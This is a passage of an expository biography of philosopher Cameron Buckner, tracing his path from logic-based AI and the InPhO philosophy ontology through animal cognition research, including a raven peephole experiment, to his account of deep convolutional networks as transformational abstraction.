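# Cameron Buckner: a career from logic-based AI and animal cognition to the philosophy of deep learning

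## Training in computer science and philosophy, and the Indiana Philosophy Ontology project

Cameron Buckner is a philosopher of cognitive science who holds the Donald F. Cronin Chair in the Humanities at the University of Florida. He writes mainly about nonhuman minds, both animal and artificial. His book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023) relates recent neural networks to the empiricist tradition in philosophy, which holds that the mind draws its specific concepts from experience. He began in an older kind of artificial intelligence based on hand-written logical rules, helped build a computer map of philosophy as a doctoral student, and turned to neural networks only after years of work on animal cognition.

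In his curriculum vitae, Buckner (2024) lists these degrees and posts:

- 2004: B.S. in computer science and B.A. in philosophy, Texas Tech University
- 2011: Ph.D. in philosophy, Indiana University, Bloomington
- 2011–2013: Humboldt Postdoctoral Fellow, Ruhr University Bochum, Germany
- 2011–2013: visiting assistant professor, University of Houston
- 2013–2014: postdoctoral fellow and director of the Digital Humanities Initiative, University of Houston
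- 2014–2019: assistant professor, University of Houston
- 2019–2024: associate professor, University of Houston
- 2024 onward: professor and Cronin Chair, University of Florida

Much of this account of Buckner's early years relies on his own statements in his curriculum vitae, his profile on PhilPeople (an online directory of philosophers), and a 2022 podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 142 Cameron Buckner*. University records independently confirm his doctorate and his Florida chair, but he is the only source for his reasons for changing fields.

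### Logic-based AI and the turn to philosophy

Buckner began his academic career in logic-based artificial intelligence, according to his PhilPeople profile. A programmer in this tradition writes down what a system should know as explicit symbols and adds rules of inference, which the system uses to derive what follows. In the interview, Buckner traced the idea back to Aristotle. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss Aristotle within the first few pages of the field's standard textbook, and find in his work something close to an algorithm for a rational agent. The agent works backward from a given goal through the steps needed to achieve it, until it reaches something it can do now.

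Texas Tech University's *Knowledge Representation Lab* was devoted to this approach. It studied "purely logical agents", programs that represent the world entirely as a theory in some logical language, and whether one such language, A-Prolog, was good enough to build them with. Buckner's curriculum vitae lists no position in the lab, so the lab's work is better taken as an example of logic-based AI at his university than as part of his own career.

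According to the profile, Buckner moved to philosophy because work in logic-based AI made him curious about how classical models of reasoning relate to the ways humans and animals actually solve problems, which he describes as usually very different. Consistency is one example. An ideal logical agent should check each new belief against everything else it believes, and the work this takes grows explosively as beliefs accumulate. People don't do this, but they mostly get by with rules of thumb, which psychologists call heuristics, even though some of their beliefs conflict.

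The titles of Buckner's early talks fit this reason, though it dates from years later and may owe something to hindsight. In February 2005, the year after his first degrees, he spoke to the University of Cincinnati's philosophy department on "Inferential Heuristics: Modeling the Mind's Good, Bad, and Ugly". At Indiana he presented a poster on the role of rationality in cognitive science in 2007 and a paper, "Heuristics Are a Natural Kind", in 2009. The titles are weak evidence of what he argued, but they show that his interest began early.

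He did not give up logic programming on the way. His first large project as a philosopher depended on it.

### The Indiana Philosophy Ontology project

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* is free online, and its volunteer authors revise their entries as scholarship develops. This continual revision is its great strength, but it also makes the encyclopedia hard to index. Because entries are added and changed at different times, cross-references, search keywords and tables of contents compiled by hand are always out of date, and volunteers cannot monitor the whole encyclopedia for changes that affect their own entries.

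Colin Allen, a philosopher at Indiana, knew the problem first-hand because he had been an associate editor of the encyclopedia since 2001. He created the Indiana Philosophy Ontology project, or InPhO, with Buckner and the computer scientist Mathias Niepert. Ruhr University Bochum dates the project to 2005 and credits Buckner as a co-founder. They planned to have software do most of the indexing and to ask philosophers only for the judgements that software could not make.

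In *From encyclopedia to ontology*, Buckner, Niepert and Allen (2011) define a computational ontology as a directed acyclic graph: a network of concepts joined by one-way links that never loop back. This sense of "ontology" has little to do with the philosophical study of being. Each link in the graph stands for the relation "is a". In their example, Brunello di Montalcino is a red wine, and red wine is a wine, so every Brunello is a wine. Adding individuals to the graph, such as the Brunello of one particular estate, turns the ontology into a knowledge base. It can also hold facts that are not about classification, such as that this wine goes with Parmesan.

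Philosophical ideas are harder to classify than wines. InPhO's developers classified ideas by subject, so the top category, philosophical idea, divides into ideas about epistemology, ideas about ethics, ideas about logic and so on. They still had to decide which items were categories and which were individuals within a category. Connectionism, the view that networks of simple units can model the mind, might be an individual under the philosophy of artificial intelligence or a category with items of its own. As a rule of thumb, they treated the most specific titles of encyclopedia articles as individuals. Connectionism's classification would therefore depend on how much space the encyclopedia gave it.

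Building such a graph by hand takes "double experts", people trained in both the subject and ontology design. Such people are rare, and their work has to start again when the subject changes. The InPhO team made a small initial structure by hand, then split up the rest of the job.

Software counts how often terms appear near one another in the encyclopedia. It uses these counts to rank candidates for the broader term above each term and for related terms elsewhere in the ontology. This method is inexpensive and can run continuously, but how close terms are in a text is a poor guide to their meaning.

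The rankings determine which pairs of terms a volunteer philosopher sees. The volunteer judges how closely related the two terms are and which is more general. This task requires knowledge of philosophy but not of graphs or logic.

**Logical inference.** A program takes in the ratings and works out a hierarchy that respects them.

One pair of terms from the 2011 paper shows why the project combined statistical analysis with expert judgment. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing or hoping that something is so. An anaphor is an expression, typically a pronoun, that gets its reference from an earlier one. The statistical analysis ranked "anaphor" among the best candidates for a broader term above "propositional attitudes". Two of the three authors were philosophers of mind, and they took this for a mistake. A search of the encyclopedia showed that the terms were connected because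 sentences with anaphors pose a problem for Gottlob Frege's theory of propositional attitudes. On that theory, a name inside a report of someone's belief stands for a way of thinking of an object rather than for the object itself. Yet in "Ann believes that Venus is bright, and it is", the word "it" gets its reference from "Venus" and plainly means the planet.

So the software had found a real connection but misclassified it, because beliefs are not a kind of anaphor. InPhO represents such connections as semantic crosslinks. A concept appears only once within each subdiscipline, and crosslinks connect it to relevant ideas that experts have placed in distant parts of the graph.

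The inference step drew on Buckner's earlier field. Niepert, Buckner and Allen described it in *Answer set programming on expert feedback to populate and extend dynamic ontologies* (2008). Answer set programming is a kind of logic programming in which the programmer states a problem as rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that satisfy them. A-Prolog, the Texas Tech group's language, is an answer set programming language. An answer set program can draw a conclusion by default and withdraw it when an exception comes to light, whereas in classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion.

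As a simplified example, suppose a rule for building the hierarchy puts X under Y if raters judge X narrower than Y and closely related to it, unless X already sits under a narrower heading within Y. Suppose also that the ratings support placing connectionism under both philosophy of mind and philosophy of artificial intelligence, and philosophy of artificial intelligence under philosophy of mind. The solver then files connectionism only under philosophy of artificial intelligence, because a direct link to philosophy of mind would be redundant.

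Disagreement between raters is harder to handle. If one philosopher calls term *p* narrower than term *q* and another says the reverse, the two judgements cannot both hold in a graph without loops. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so a single disagreement would make the whole database useless. To avoid this, the designer can label the first judgement *a* and the second *b*, and give the solver two rules: accept *a* unless *b* holds, and accept *b* unless *a* holds. There are then exactly two answer sets, {*a*} and {*b*}. The empty set fails because both rules would fire if neither judgement held. The set {*a*, *b*} fails because each judgement blocks the rule that supports the other. The solver therefore returns two consistent hierarchies instead of one inconsistent one, and the designer can add a rule for choosing between them, such as preferring the better-qualified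 rater.

The resulting hierarchy is hard to evaluate because there is no correct hierarchy of philosophy to compare it with. In *Two Methods for Evaluating Dynamic Ontologies* (2010), Jaimie Murdock, Buckner and Allen proposed two scores to use instead. The volatility score measures how much the hierarchy changes between versions as feedback is added. The violation score measures how far its structure conflicts with the statistical relations in the underlying texts. Both are useful for comparing versions of InPhO, but they are weaker evidence that the hierarchy is right, because a hierarchy can be stable and still wrong, and the violation score relies on the same texts used to suggest the links.

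Kai Eckert, Niepert, Buckner, Allen and other colleagues also put the same sort of questions to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In *Crowdsourcing the Assembly of Concept Hierarchies* (2010), they found that the workers' answers could yield results comparable in quality to those from experts. Perhaps a careful reader could do much of what philosophers did for InPhO.

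Four grants funded the project. Indiana University provided $43,000 for 2006 and 2007. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency, gave $29,800 in start-up funds for 2007–2008 and $400,000 for 2009–2011. From 2011 the Endowment and the German Research Foundation jointly supported work at Indiana and at the University of Mannheim, where Niepert then worked. The German share was €126,400. Buckner gives the American share as $172,215 in his curriculum vitae, while Allen gives $179,671 in his. Buckner says he co-wrote the proposal and worked as a graduate researcher for all four grants.

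Philosophers were bound to object that a map of their discipline takes sides in its debates. Where someone files an idea can depend on what they think of it, and terms that often occur together in an encyclopedia may not belong together in a good theory. Buckner and colleagues replied by distinguishing descriptive adequacy, which means showing philosophy as people now practise it well enough to be of practical use, from normative adequacy, which means showing how it *ought* to be organised. They claimed only descriptive adequacy for InPhO, and argued that it describes the field better than the usual method of relying on a handful of philosophers' own sense of it. Each of those philosophers is inclined to think their own problems central, and none is well read in the whole field. In response to the fear that an official map would freeze debate, Buckner and colleagues said they thought a clear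 statement would more likely provoke philosophers to attack it.

I find this persuasive against the charge of legislating for philosophy, but less so against a milder worry. A map that steers readers around an encyclopedia affects what they read, and so, over time, how students see the discipline, even if the map is meant only to describe it.

The authors conceded more on a technical point. Critics said that "is a" should hold everywhere, as it does for wine, whereas many of InPhO's links hold only within a particular philosophical discussion. The authors agreed and proposed reading the links conditionally, so that A is a B within the context given by B's place in the hierarchy. This works well enough for an encyclopedia, but it means that another program cannot safely take a link from InPhO and reason with it elsewhere. Exchanging data between projects is one of the main reasons for building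 computational ontologies.

Beyond indexing, the same paper discusses how much of what words mean a machine can recover from the words that appear around them, and how much requires a body, senses, memory or emotions. It states that nobody yet had a general answer.

### Philosophers' intuitions and the dissertation

While InPhO was collecting philosophers' judgements, Buckner was also helping to question how philosophers use their judgements about thought experiments to test theories. *Are Philosophers Expert Intuiters?* (2010), which he wrote with Jonathan Weinberg, Chad Gonnerman and Joshua Alexander, concerns this practice. Experimental philosophers had put such cases to ordinary people, usually undergraduates, and reported patterns in the answers that cast doubt on relying on intuition. A popular response, the expertise defence, holds that trained philosophers would not make the same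 mistakes. As the abstract on PhilPeople points out, this is an empirical claim, and it needs evidence that philosophical training gives enough protection. The paper draws on psychological research which suggests that people are bad at predicting where training will produce expertise. It then considers three things that a philosopher's special skill might consist in, which are better-organised concepts, a command of established theories, and practice in handling hypothetical cases. It finds no good reason to think that any of them provides the protection. Timothy Williamson replied in *Philosophical Expertise and the Burden of Proof* (2011) that training normally improves performance in an academic discipline, so the critics must show that philosophy is an exception. The dispute then depends largely on whether training improves intuition as it does other philosophical skills. It is easy to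 credit training with skill at spotting bad arguments, because other philosophers will point out a missed flaw, but they may never correct a mistaken verdict on an imaginary case.

Buckner completed a doctorate at Indiana University in 2011 with a dissertation titled *Learning from Mistakes: Error Correction and the Nature of Cognition*, directed by Colin Allen. According to Ruhr University Bochum, it concerned the structure of cognition and the nature of mental content, meaning what a thought is about and what makes it about that. Allen was a natural supervisor for a student with a background in computing. He had published a logic textbook and a primer on the programming language Lisp, and had written *Species of Mind* (1997), on the study of animal minds in the wild, with the biologist Marc Bekoff. Buckner had been presenting work on animals at Indiana since at least 2008, while also working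 on InPhO.

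## Cognition, association and what animals represent

Buckner's dissertation was about cognition and mental content, two subjects that come up whenever comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, try to explain what an animal does. He worked on both for another ten years, first at Bochum and then at Houston, and co-wrote an experimental study of ravens during that time.

### Cognition and "mere association"

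Association is learning by linking things that occur together, as when a dog comes to salivate at a bell that usually precedes food. Most comparative psychologists credit an animal with something more, such as a mental map or a memory of a particular event, only after they rule out association. This practice owes much to C. Lloyd Morgan, one of the founders of the field. His 1894 rule, now known as Morgan's Canon, forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it.

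Philosophers still argue about what the Canon requires and why researchers should follow it. Curry, in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, complains that readers often take it to condemn every mentalistic interpretation that has a behaviourist alternative, when Morgan only wanted researchers to stop accepting mentalistic interpretations by default. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, defend Morgan's own argument, which philosophers had generally thought fatally flawed. Buckner (2011), in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'*, gives a more practical reason for checking association first. Association is so common that scientists should rule it out before proposing a rarer cause. Sea slugs and fruit flies learn by it, and so does a rat's spinal cord after surgeons have cut its connection to the brain.

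The paper grew out of a 2010 conference session whose organisers, Blaisdell and Weiss (2011), in *The Interface between Learning and Cognition*, thought the field no nearer to agreement than it had been in the 1960s. Associative models had by then become so powerful that several researchers, including Buckner's own supervisor, Colin Allen, were questioning the whole distinction. Buckner set out the threat as an argument:

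1. Cognitive and associative explanations of behaviour exclude each other.
2. Associative models will very probably explain all behaviour in the end.
3. If cognition explains no behaviour, it does not exist.
4. So cognition very probably does not exist.

He replies that the argument uses "associative" in two senses. In the first premise, it describes a process in the animal. In the second, it describes a model, which is a diagram or set of equations built from nodes and links. A model built from links does not show that the process it depicts is merely associative, just as a black-and-white photograph does not show that its subject is black and white.

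Researchers need a way to tell cognitive processes from associative ones. Some classify a process by the kind of model that fits it, with rules and propositions for cognition and links for association, but these notations are flexible enough to describe almost any process. Others use a behavioural test, such as whether an animal that knows a route can take a shortcut. Such a test shows what the animal can do but not how it does it. Buckner argued that neither method works alone and that each should be used to correct the other.

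*A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition* (2015) was his attempt to combine them. It borrows the philosopher Richard Boyd's idea that a category is a natural kind if many scientifically interesting properties occur together in its members because of a shared causal mechanism. No single property has to be present in every case. Buckner took eight kinds of flexibility from the tests that comparative psychologists use, and identified cognition with whatever kind of process tends to show them together. A process can lack one of the eight and still be cognitive, but having only one or two is not enough.

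Backward blocking is a case where the line between association and cognition is hard to draw. Suppose an animal learns that a light and a tone together bring food, and then that the light alone brings food. It then responds less to the tone, even though it has not heard the tone again. It seems to have worked out that the light was the cause all along. Early associative models could not produce this effect because they changed only the links to cues present on a given trial. Later models could, because they used the earlier pairing of the light and the tone.

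Researchers then tested a harder case. Food follows a light and click together, and a click and tone together, but not the tone alone. The click must therefore predict the food, which makes the light redundant. Animals do respond less to the light, even though it never appeared with the tone. The Extended Comparator Hypothesis, a 2001 model, reproduced this result as well by comparing chains of associations. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli, two leading sceptics about animal minds, asked whether such a model was associative or cognitive.

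On Buckner's theory, the answer depends on the animal. If the mechanism that produces the effect also passes the other tests in the cluster, the model is a low-level description of cognition. If it fails them, the associationists are right about it. This turns a verbal dispute into one that experiments could investigate. The approach depends on the abilities actually occurring together and on comparative psychologists having chosen good tests. Buckner expects some revision, and would drop an ability from the list if it proved to have a separate mechanism.

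In his curriculum vitae, Buckner lists a June 2013 workshop at Bochum, "What Is Cognition?", for which he, Ellen Fridland, Albert Newen and Michael Pauen obtained €11,995 from the German Research Foundation. Buckner and Fridland later edited an issue of the journal *Synthese* under the same title (2017). Buckner, Newen, Pauen and Richard Moore obtained a second grant of the same size for a 2015 conference in Berlin on the nature and origins of human cognition.

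### Anthropofabulation

Even a good test is unfair if researchers set the pass mark so high that hardly anyone could reach it. Morgan's Canon doesn't prevent this, because it is meant to prevent anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to animals on thin evidence. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), Buckner named an opposite bias.

He started from anthropocentrism, the habit of treating the human mind as the standard for all others. It can affect which tasks researchers choose and which animals interest them. It can also lead them to define a vague psychological term so that only human-level ability satisfies it. Anthropofabulation combines such a definition with an exaggerated idea of how well humans perform. Some psychologists, for instance, deny that animals remember particular events because they think remembering requires consciously replaying the past.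 But human memory is largely reconstruction, and people sincerely report remembering things that never happened.

Buckner's main example was theory of mind, also called mindreading: the ability to attribute mental states such as seeing or believing to others. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Theory of mind" is vague. Nobody has settled how reliably, or in how many kinds of situation, an inner state must track another's mental state to count as representing it.
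2. The standard cannot be perfection, because a representation must be able to go wrong. Low reliability can even be sensible. A subordinate animal that flees at doubtful signs of anger wastes some effort but avoids being killed.
3. Povinelli and his colleagues set the standard at the top of the human range, an abstract understanding of mental states that works in any context.
4. People seldom perform at that level. Povinelli himself accepts that they do not rely on this ability in most everyday dealings with one another.
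5. A definition should earn its place by how many cases it covers and how much it explains about them. One that leaves out most of human social life covers very little.
6. An animal's failure to meet the sceptics' standard is therefore a poor reason for denying it a theory of mind.

Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk had already rejected the charge of all-or-nothing thinking, saying they would credit an animal that could represent perception but not belief. Buckner accepts this but thinks it misses his complaint, which is about how reliably and widely the animal must represent perception to get that credit. A sceptic can still reply that a strict definition identifies something special about humans that may explain language and culture. Buckner accepts the study of exceptional human abilities but objects to calling them the only genuine form of a capacity when other researchers plainly meant something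 more modest.

His remedy comes from David Hume, who argued in 1739 that if humans and animals share a mental operation, the same hypothesis must explain it in both. Buckner concludes that researchers should use criteria that ordinary people would meet and test both species under comparable conditions. Many experiments don't meet this standard. The primatologist Christophe Boesch pointed out that they compare captive chimpanzees with free-ranging humans, and apes on their own with children whose parents are nearby. Povinelli and Timothy Eddy's chimpanzees failed a set of tasks in 1996. Another group's chimpanzees passed some of the same tasks in 2008, perhaps because these chimpanzees had more experience working with people.

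Hume also wanted explanations to fit children, but the result of applying this rule depends on the children's age. Animals will almost certainly meet a standard for theory of mind set by six-month-old babies, and none will meet one set by twenty-year-olds. Buckner recommends choosing the age case by case, preferably before human upbringing has given children an advantage that no animal could have. This advice is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which age to use, which is the most important choice.

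### Seeing, or only following a gaze

The dispute over mindreading had been stuck for years on an experiment with chimpanzees. Brian Hare, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and Bryan Agnetta (2000) put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of an enclosure. Some food lay in the open and some behind a barrier that hid it from the dominant. The subordinate got a small head start and tended to go for the food that the dominant could not see.

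Supporters concluded that the subordinate knew what the dominant could see. Penn and Povinelli replied that the subordinate needed only to represent the dominant's line of gaze, the line from its head or eyes to the first solid object. Gaze is visible, unlike seeing, but the two are so closely correlated that both accounts predict the same behaviour. Philosophers call this the "logical problem". Dozens of further experiments on half a dozen species did not settle the dispute.

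Buckner's *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* (2014) responded to the philosopher Robert Lurz, who had made the most impressive attempt to design an experiment that would show whether animals represent mental states or only the observable evidence for them. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Lurz's approach runs into a logical problem of its own, which suggests that the difficulty is more general. In the Brain Inspired interview, Buckner said that the two sides agree completely about what a chimpanzee will do in a series of situations. They disagree about whether it represents a perceptual state because they have different, mostly unstated, theories of what representing something involves. Povinelli, whom Buckner praises for being explicit, requires a state that keeps track of seeing across a very wide and perhaps unlimited range of situations. Buckner objects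 that humans have no such state either, since they too have to work from what they can observe.

The experiments are still useful. If part of the dispute is about how many different cues an animal can use, an experimenter can test the animal with a new one.

### The ravens and the peephole

Ravens hide food and steal one another's stores, so they have reason to care who is watching. Thomas Bugnyar, a biologist at the University of Vienna, had studied this behaviour for years. He and his colleague Stephan Reber ran the new experiment from May to October 2013 at the Haidlhof Research Station in Austria. Buckner lectured on animal theory of mind at Vienna that July, and in 2015 he had a $6,000 grant from Houston to do research in Vienna's cognitive biology department.

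Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, began with ten hand-raised ravens. A wooden wall with two windows separated two rooms. Each window had a cover with a two-centimetre peephole that the experimenters could open or close separately. A raven received cheese and dried dog food in one room and had four minutes to hide it. In the "observed" condition, the covers were open and the bird could see another raven in the other room. In the "non-observed" condition, the covers were closed and the bird could hear the other raven but not see it. The peepholes stayed shut in both conditions.

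Each raven then learned to use a peephole. An experimenter on the other side called its name and held up a piece of cheese. When the raven looked through the hole, the experimenter buried the cheese in the sand and let the bird in to search. To pass, it had to find the cheese within 30 seconds, twice in a row, on two consecutive days. Nine birds passed. The tenth, Rufus, seemed frightened of the peepholes and dropped out.

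In the test, the covers were closed and one peephole was open. The next room was empty, but a hidden loudspeaker played a raven's calls and the sound of wings. The ravens had never seen another raven at a peephole, so they had no gaze to follow or remember. Each bird had two such trials, mixed in with eight ordinary ones.

The researchers measured how long each raven took to finish hiding food and how often it went back to improve a hiding place, since both had differed between the original conditions. With the peephole open, the ravens finished faster (p = 0.012) and made fewer improvements (p = 0.024) than in the non-observed condition. Both p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons. The test statistic for speed is the most extreme possible with nine birds, so every bird was faster.

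The claim that ravens treated the peephole just like an open window is less secure. Improvements did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.94), but for speed the p-value was 0.08, and it would have been about 0.03 without the correction. With so few birds, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there was none. The ravens also showed no reliable grasp of the peephole's angle of view. They made an average of 2.78 stores out of view from the peephole and 1.78 in view, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.297).

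Bugnyar and colleagues considered several simpler explanations. The birds had not learned to treat an open peephole as a signal to hide food quickly, because they had never hidden food near one. Wariness of strange-sounding recordings should have made them hold back in general, but they went on hiding food and returning to look at it. They cut back only on touching their stores, which gives a hiding place away to a watching raven. A computer model that attributes this kind of behaviour to stress predicts more hiding and more return visits under observation, but the birds did the opposite.

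One associative explanation is still possible: a raven might associate an open peephole with food that a bird can take, associate raven calls with thieves, and become protective when it meets both cues together. But in training the raven was the thief, so the peephole had meant gaining food. A simple association with gaining food gives a bird no reason to guard against losing it, so the explanation also needs something that reverses the roles.

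A sceptic can accept that reversal and still doubt that the raven understands seeing. Perhaps the raven learned that a hole lets a straight line run from an eye to a piece of food, and guards against such lines whether or not it can see the eye. This is a richer ability than reacting to a visible gaze, so the experiment counts against the cruder sceptical view, but it does not show that the raven has any idea of another animal's mind.

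Later discussion of the study has been mixed. *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* treats it as a version of a test that the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed for chimpanzees. In her design, the chimpanzees try on two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, distinguishable only by colour, and then meet others wearing them. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) acknowledges that the raven study is "only one experiment" and that some sceptics remain unconvinced, among them Lurz and a group that includes Povinelli. He also cites a 2016 chimpanzee study with a similar design and result, in which the learned cue was the colour of boxes with hidden objects inside.

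### The forward-looking theory of content

In the Brain Inspired interview, Buckner said that the raven experiment "was inspired by this type of view", meaning his own theory of what gives a mental state its content. This is plausible even though the full theory appeared only in 2022, because he had given a lecture called "Learning from Mistakes: A Neo-Dretskean Theory of Content" at Indiana in 2009, four years before the experiment began.

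Fred Dretske, the philosopher in that title, thought that a brain state gets its content from past learning. At first, the state just happens to occur when a certain thing is around. If a movement is rewarded when that thing is present, learning puts the state in control of the movement. From then on, the state's function is to indicate the thing, and it misrepresents if it occurs when the thing is absent. Buckner calls the idea ingenious but finds a dilemma in it. If the state had to match the thing perfectly during learning, its content is definite, but a learner could never make a mistake, which is plainly false. If a looser match is enough, too many things qualify as the content.

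The standard example is a frog that shoots its tongue at flies and also at small pellets flicked past it. In the frog's history, flies, food and small dark moving specks all occurred together. It is hard to tell from that history which of them the frog's inner state represents, and so whether snapping at a pellet is a mistake.

Buckner instead holds that a state represents whatever the animal would be likely to track better if it revised that state in response to its own errors. A frog that keeps swallowing pellets however many it gets cannot correct itself, so its state is not about flies in this richer sense. At most, it is about small dark moving things. A three-year-old who calls a tiger a big kitty, by contrast, will probably learn to tell the two apart, so her concept is already about cats, and she has made a mistake.

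The animal does not need to know in advance where its learning will end up, because it compares its predictions only with what it senses next. If it takes a plastic decoy for a duck, it expects quacking and feathers, does not get them, and adjusts which features it relies on. Over many such corrections, its concept settles on something in the environment that supports stable predictions.

Buckner uses a neural network model of the hippocampus by Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers to explain how this could work in a brain. The network learns to predict its next input, but it has fewer units in the middle than at either end, so it cannot memorise everything. Instead, it separates situations that lead to different results and merges those that lead to the same ones. Buckner suggests that the ravens similarly learned that watching through a peephole led to the same opportunities for theft as watching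 in the open, and merged the two. What they already knew about guarding food from a watcher would then have carried over to the peephole.

The theory also suggests a way to test the gaze dispute. If an animal represents seeing, it should be able to learn new signs of seeing when gaze is absent, which an animal that represents only gaze should fail to do. Buckner concludes that "seeing" was always the right description of what the ravens represented. One new cue is not enough to support that conclusion, because representing an unobstructed line from eye to food would also explain the result, and Buckner's own standard requires an open-ended variety of cues.

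Agents that can no longer learn pose a more awkward problem. The interviewer on Brain Inspired asked about a trained machine learning model that answers a hundred questions correctly after its makers have frozen its connections, and about an old neighbour who refuses to be taught anything, and whether their states have less content. Buckner accepted that the neighbour's states probably have different contents from those of a more flexible person. He added that what matters is how an agent would respond, with its present capacity for learning, if it could explore its surroundings indefinitely, not its actual future.

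This covers an agent that could learn but never gets the chance, though not the frozen model, which cannot revise anything. On Buckner's theory, two copies of a network could give identical answers for identical internal reasons and still represent different things because only one can be trained further. He is willing to accept such consequences because, he argues, psychologists attribute content to predict behaviour, including how an agent will behave after it finds out that it was wrong, and the two copies differ in that respect.

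## How questions about animals led to deep learning

Buckner had argued that a process made of associations can still count as cognition if it is flexible enough. That left him with an old problem for anyone who thinks minds learn mostly from experience. Linking one sight or sound to another gives an animal expectations about particular things, but it is not obvious how the animal gets from those expectations to a general category, such as prey or chair, or to a reason for doing one thing rather than another.

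### Reasons without language

Buckner wrote about reasons in "Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds", which *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* published online in 2017 and in an issue in 2019. The article is usually dated 2019, but its earlier online publication explains how it won the American Philosophical Association's Article Prize for 2018.

The article opposes a view that Buckner calls Classical Inferentialism, which holds that a creature without language cannot make rational inferences. The view is appealing if an inference is a step from one sentence-like thought to another by following a rule. José Luis Bermúdez, for example, doubted that animals have any general competence with such rules, and attributed apparent cases to skills limited to one kind of task.

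Buckner instead develops Donald Davidson's idea that a practical inference is fundamentally a judgement about what kind of thing one is dealing with. The animal compares its situation with others it knows and acts on the similarity. *Do animals think rationally?*, a University of Houston news release (Kever, 2017), gives one of Buckner's examples. Lions usually leave giraffes alone because a giraffe's kick can crush a skull, but lions in the Selous Game Reserve have reportedly learned that a giraffe in a sandy river bed can get stuck or trip, which makes it suitable prey.

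Such a judgement can be rational in two senses. It is rational in the explanatory sense if the lion's own way of representing the giraffe explains what the lion does. It is rational in the justificatory sense if the features the lion relies on actually correlate with success in its environment. Neither sense requires the lion to know why this giraffe strikes it as prey.

Buckner also wanted to show that animals have some control over judgements whose grounds they cannot inspect. He pointed to evidence that some animals have an internal signal of how confident they are and can use it to choose between options. This supports his case better than the field examples do, because an animal that holds back when it is unsure comes closer to weighing a reason. Elephant matriarchs in Kenya's Amboseli National Park, for example, can tell Maasai men, who sometimes kill elephants, from Kamba men and from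 women and children, who pose no threat, but they might have learned to do this through simple conditioning.

Philosophers still disagree about how much a thinker must grasp to infer. A common requirement is that the thinker take the premises to support the conclusion, which seems to require reflection. Melis (2026), in *The study of inference in philosophy and comparative psychology*, argues that thinkers can do this without reflection. If so, the requirement need not exclude animals.

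An account based on similarity also has to explain how an animal notices the right similarities. For example, a giraffe on sand looks much more like a giraffe on firm ground than like a trapped buffalo. By 2017 Buckner thought that artificial neural networks could help explain this. He lists a March talk to the Southern Society for Philosophy and Psychology, "From Association to Reason: The Power of Transformational Abstraction", and an April talk to the International Conference on Comparative Cognition, "From Association to Cognition: Bootstrapping Hierarchical Abstraction". When he spoke to the Society for Philosophy and Psychology that summer, he had changed the subtitle of "From Association to Reason" to "Transformational Abstraction in Deep Learning Neural Networks", making it the first talk on his list with deep learning in its title.

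### Transformational abstraction

Buckner set out the full argument in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), which begins with a notorious passage in John Locke. Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley mocked this because nobody can picture a triangle with inconsistent properties. He and David Hume held that we reason about one particular triangle after another and let them stand for the rest. On this view, the mind needs some way to pick suitable examples and ignore their accidental features. Hume credited this ability to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul" and thought nobody could explain it.

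So empiricists could not explain how the mind gets from particular examples to a general category, or how it gets from the category back to good examples.

A deep neural network is a program made of many layers of simple units, and it learns the strengths of the connections between them from data. Buckner thinks that one type, the deep convolutional neural network, does what Locke was struggling to describe. It alternates between filtering and pooling. A filter responds to one feature, such as an edge, wherever that feature occurs in an image. Pooling then keeps only the strongest response from a group of neighbouring places, so the next layer can register the feature without its exact position.

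A strip of four pixels, with 0 for dark and 1 for light, is enough to show this. The filter subtracts each pixel from the one on its right, and pooling takes the largest result.

| Strip | After the filter | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The first two strips have an edge in different places, so the filter's outputs for them differ. After pooling, those outputs are the same, but the blank strip's is still different. A change from light to dark would give −1 and go undetected, so the network needs a second filter that subtracts in the opposite order. By pooling over both filters, it can detect an edge facing either way.

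A real network learns its filters from labelled pictures instead of having them written by hand. Each new layer applies further filters to the pooled output of the last, building angles out of lines and figures out of angles, and each round of pooling makes the network less sensitive to size, position or rotation. Engineers call these nuisance variables because they make almost everything harder to recognize. By Buckner's definition, one format is more abstract than another, for a given range of tasks, if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation those tasks involve.

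Reusing filters also makes learning much easier. The filter in the example has two weights, which the network applies at all three positions. A layer that connected each of the four pixels separately to each of three outputs would have twelve weights.

Buckner also describes the process geometrically. In this description, each thing an agent perceives is a point in a space, and things that seem more alike lie closer together. At first, a cat seen from the front may lie nearer to a dog seen from the front than to the same cat seen from behind. The neuroscientist James DiCarlo and his colleagues compare the categories at this stage to sheets of paper crumpled together into a ball. The network's layers gradually unfold the ball until a simple boundary separates cats from dogs. Buckner calls this repeated reshaping transformational abstraction. On his reading, Locke's general triangle is a region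 of the reshaped space where triangles of every kind lie close together, rather than a mental picture.

Closing Hume's gap requires the same process in reverse. Pooling discards information, so a network can't just run its steps backwards. Engineers got round this by adding general assumptions, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar contrast, or by training further layers to fill in the detail. One network from 2015 could generate images of new chairs from various angles.

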